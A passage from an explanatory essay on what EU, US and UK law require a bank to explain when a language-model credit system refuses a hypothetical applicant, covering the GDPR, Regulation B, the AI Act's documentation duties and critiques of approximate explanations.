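The Court didn't discuss training either. But an account of how the developer filtered web pages and rewarded helpful answers doesn't describe what happened to Ms A's data, so it seems unlikely to satisfy this test. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weight was at least about CK's data, and the Court still required the firm to explain how the actual assessment had come out so differently.

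Trade secrets can limit what a person sees, but the company doesn't decide how much. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what to pass on. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. If the bank thinks its system prompt is a secret, it would have to show the prompt to the authority or court and argue for withholding it.

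This right applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. It would not cover Ms A's case if a loan officer seriously reconsidered the model's result, but it probably would if the officer merely signed off on it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

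### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Lenders normally have 30 days to notify an applicant, and may offer to give the reasons on request instead of including them in the notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (quoted in the law firm WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*). Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

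The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and to report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below their average. With the scorecard from earlier, which starts everyone at 40 points and requires 65, the only people who just pass have a steady salary, some missed payments and no long gap:

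| Factor | Someone who just passed | Ms A | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady salary | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| No missed payments | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Gap of more than a year | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Total, with the starting 40 | 65 | 60 | −5 |

The lender would have to say where the rejected applicant fell short of one who just passed. This is a contrastive explanation in Lipton's sense, with the applicant who just passed as the foil. A language model has no separate points for each factor, so the lender couldn't subtract one applicant's points from the other's. It would have to find the principal reasons some other way, such as by changing parts of the file and seeing whether the decision changes.

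The commentary requires less than what philosophers mean by an explanation. A lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, but it must name the real factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Ms A could receive a lawful letter giving "gap in employment history" as the reason and still wonder, as Selbst and Barocas did, why anyone should judge her by it.

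The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, told other enforcement agencies in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It said that lenders can't defend themselves by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. This reasoning is close to Kroll's view that people who choose an inscrutable system are responsible for that choice.

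A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the bureau's own sample form, on which lenders tick reasons such as "length of employment". The bureau warned lenders not to tick the closest box if it doesn't describe the actual reason. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably wouldn't be an adequate explanation. If Ms A's lender ticked "length of employment", she might think her present job is too new, wait a year and apply again in vain.

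The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB reasoned that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. This reasoning is about guidance in general and doesn't imply that complexity has become a defence. The status of the 2023 circular is less clear.

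Lenders must still give reasons now that the circulars have been withdrawn, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. Neither makes an exception for complicated models, and applicants can still sue. But lenders can no longer be sure that the bureau will reject complexity as an excuse, and a court that faces the question will have to interpret the regulation without the circulars' guidance.

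### Who may read the designers' reasons

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some companies to write down why they designed a system as they did. Providers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, must keep technical documentation. *Annex IV* of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, such as "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Providers must also describe what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, how people selected and labelled them, and how the system performs for particular groups.

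Annex XI contains the same phrase about design choices but covers general-purpose models, such as the one the bank licensed. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the annex's current text. The developer must describe the training process and techniques, the number of data points, the type and origin of the data, and how it filtered the data and looked for biases. This is essentially the training recipe and the designers' reasons.

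Ms A has no right to read any of it. The European Commission can demand the developer's documentation, and if that isn't enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model and request access to the source code. Officials who receive this material must protect trade secrets. The Act requires the developer to publish only a summary of the training content.

Under Annex XII, the developer must give the bank, which builds on its model, a description of the architecture, the intended tasks, and the type and origin of the training data. The annex doesn't mention the reasons for the design. The bank probably counts as the provider of its own lending system, since it turned a general-purpose model into a tool for assessing credit. It would then have to write the Annex IV documentation, including the reasons for design choices that the developer mostly made.

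The documentation helps regulators assess the system, but it won't necessarily explain why the system has a particular tendency. An official who reads that the training data included a lot of career advice would know only where a bias against career gaps might have come from. Retraining experiments could show whether it did come from there, but the annexes don't require them.

Testing the bank's system may be more productive. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the national authority that supervises high-risk systems. If the documentation doesn't settle whether a lender has discriminated, these bodies can ask the authority to organise tests. This could matter if a model penalises gaps in employment, which may disadvantage women because they take more parental leave than men.

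### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a company relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects them. The company that uses the system, here the bank, must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and explain the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention training data or design choices.

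Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. Article 86 could still help Ms A if a loan officer made the final decision based on the model's output, because, unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision.

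It is harder to say when the right begins. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties. The relevant dates are now:

| Duty or right | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' documentation under Annexes XI and XII | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Explanations under Article 86 | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading |
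| Annex IV documentation for credit systems | 2 December 2027 |

Before the amendment, the Austrian social affairs ministry gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). The amendment postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, dates that the amendment doesn't specifically address are unchanged. On this reading, Ms A already has the right.

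The bank could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It could also cite a clause exempting high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Both arguments are plausible, and a court may have to decide which reading is right. Meanwhile, Ms A is safer relying on her GDPR right.

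### Six kinds of explanation in British guidance

In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. They distinguish six types of explanation, which in Ms A's case would cover the following:

| Type | What Ms A would learn |
| --- | --- |
| Rationale | The reasons for the refusal, in plain language |
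| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which data about her the bank used, and which data trained and tested the model |
| Fairness | What the bank did to avoid bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is |
| Impact | How the bank considered the effects on applicants and on society |

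"Rationale" here means the reasons for the decision, whereas the designers' rationale discussed earlier was their reasons for the design. An account of the training recipe would mostly go under "data" and "responsibility". The guidance also separates process explanations, which show that people designed and ran a system properly, from outcome explanations, which clarify a particular result. An organisation can explain its process well and still explain a particular result badly.

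The ICO and the Turing Institute don't expect every organisation to give all six equal emphasis. They advise choosing among them according to the setting, the stakes and the audience. They advise organisations to use a model they can't interpret only after weighing the risks and finding additional tools that can explain it well enough. The guidance isn't binding. Parliament has since relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions, but people in the UK can still ask for information about a significant automated decision, contest it, and have a human reconsider it.

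### What Ms A, the bank and the regulators can demand

| Who | In the European Union | In the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ms A | Her data, how the bank used them to reach the verdict, and usually a human review | The specific principal reasons for the refusal |
| The bank, from the developer | The description of the model under Annex XII | Whatever their contract provides |
| Regulators | The developer's design choices and reasons and, from December 2027, the bank's documentation | The bank's records of the application and its reasons |

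Ms A can explain the gap in the human review, but only if she knows that it counted against her. If she hears only that the developer trained the model on a broad range of text, she won't know what to respond to.

The bank owes her an explanation but can't demand the weights, the training data or the full design rationale from the developer. It can still test the model without them by changing her file and running the model again. A bank that can't do this, perhaps because its supplier retired the model a month after the refusal, should have saved its test results or secured longer access in the contract.

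### Reasons that fit but aren't the real ones

Boris Babic and the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen think laws of this kind may encourage misleading explanations. Their 2023 article *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* is about methods, such as LIME (described earlier), that fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of one that nobody can follow. They call the resulting explanations insincere by design and argue that the simpler model's reasons aren't those that produced the decision, so a person can't safely plan around them or use them to judge whether anyone deserves blame.

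Suppose people who have been out of work have often moved house as well. The bank checks 1,000 of the model's past decisions and finds that the rule "refuse anyone with an employment gap of more than a year" matches 920 of them, while "refuse anyone who moved within the last two years" matches 915. Either rule would seem a credible reason in a refusal letter. But if the bank gives Ms A the second, she may stay at the same address for two years, apply again, and be refused again.

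Where reasons are important enough, Babic and Cohen would rather have regulators require models that people can interpret from the start, and openly accept any loss of accuracy. A scorecard would meet this requirement for loans. In medicine the loss of accuracy might lead to deaths, a trade-off they acknowledge.

Their objection is strongest against explanations that nobody has checked on the model itself. The CFPB had also warned, in its 2022 circular, that lenders who use approximate explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In the invented example, the bank can check an explanation by changing one fact at a time. If the probability of refusal stays at 0.7 when the bank makes Ms A's address older but falls to 0.3 when it removes the gap, then the gap made the difference and the move didn't. This result comes from the model that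 refused her, not from a simpler approximation of it.

Such a result can still mislead if the bank chooses which changes to report. Perhaps Ms A would also have got the loan if she had asked for ten percent less. If the bank didn't want to discuss gaps, it could mention only the amount, and its letter would still be true. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may not leave out a principal reason, but Ms A can't tell from the letter whether the bank has done so. A regulator with access to the model could find out by running her file again.
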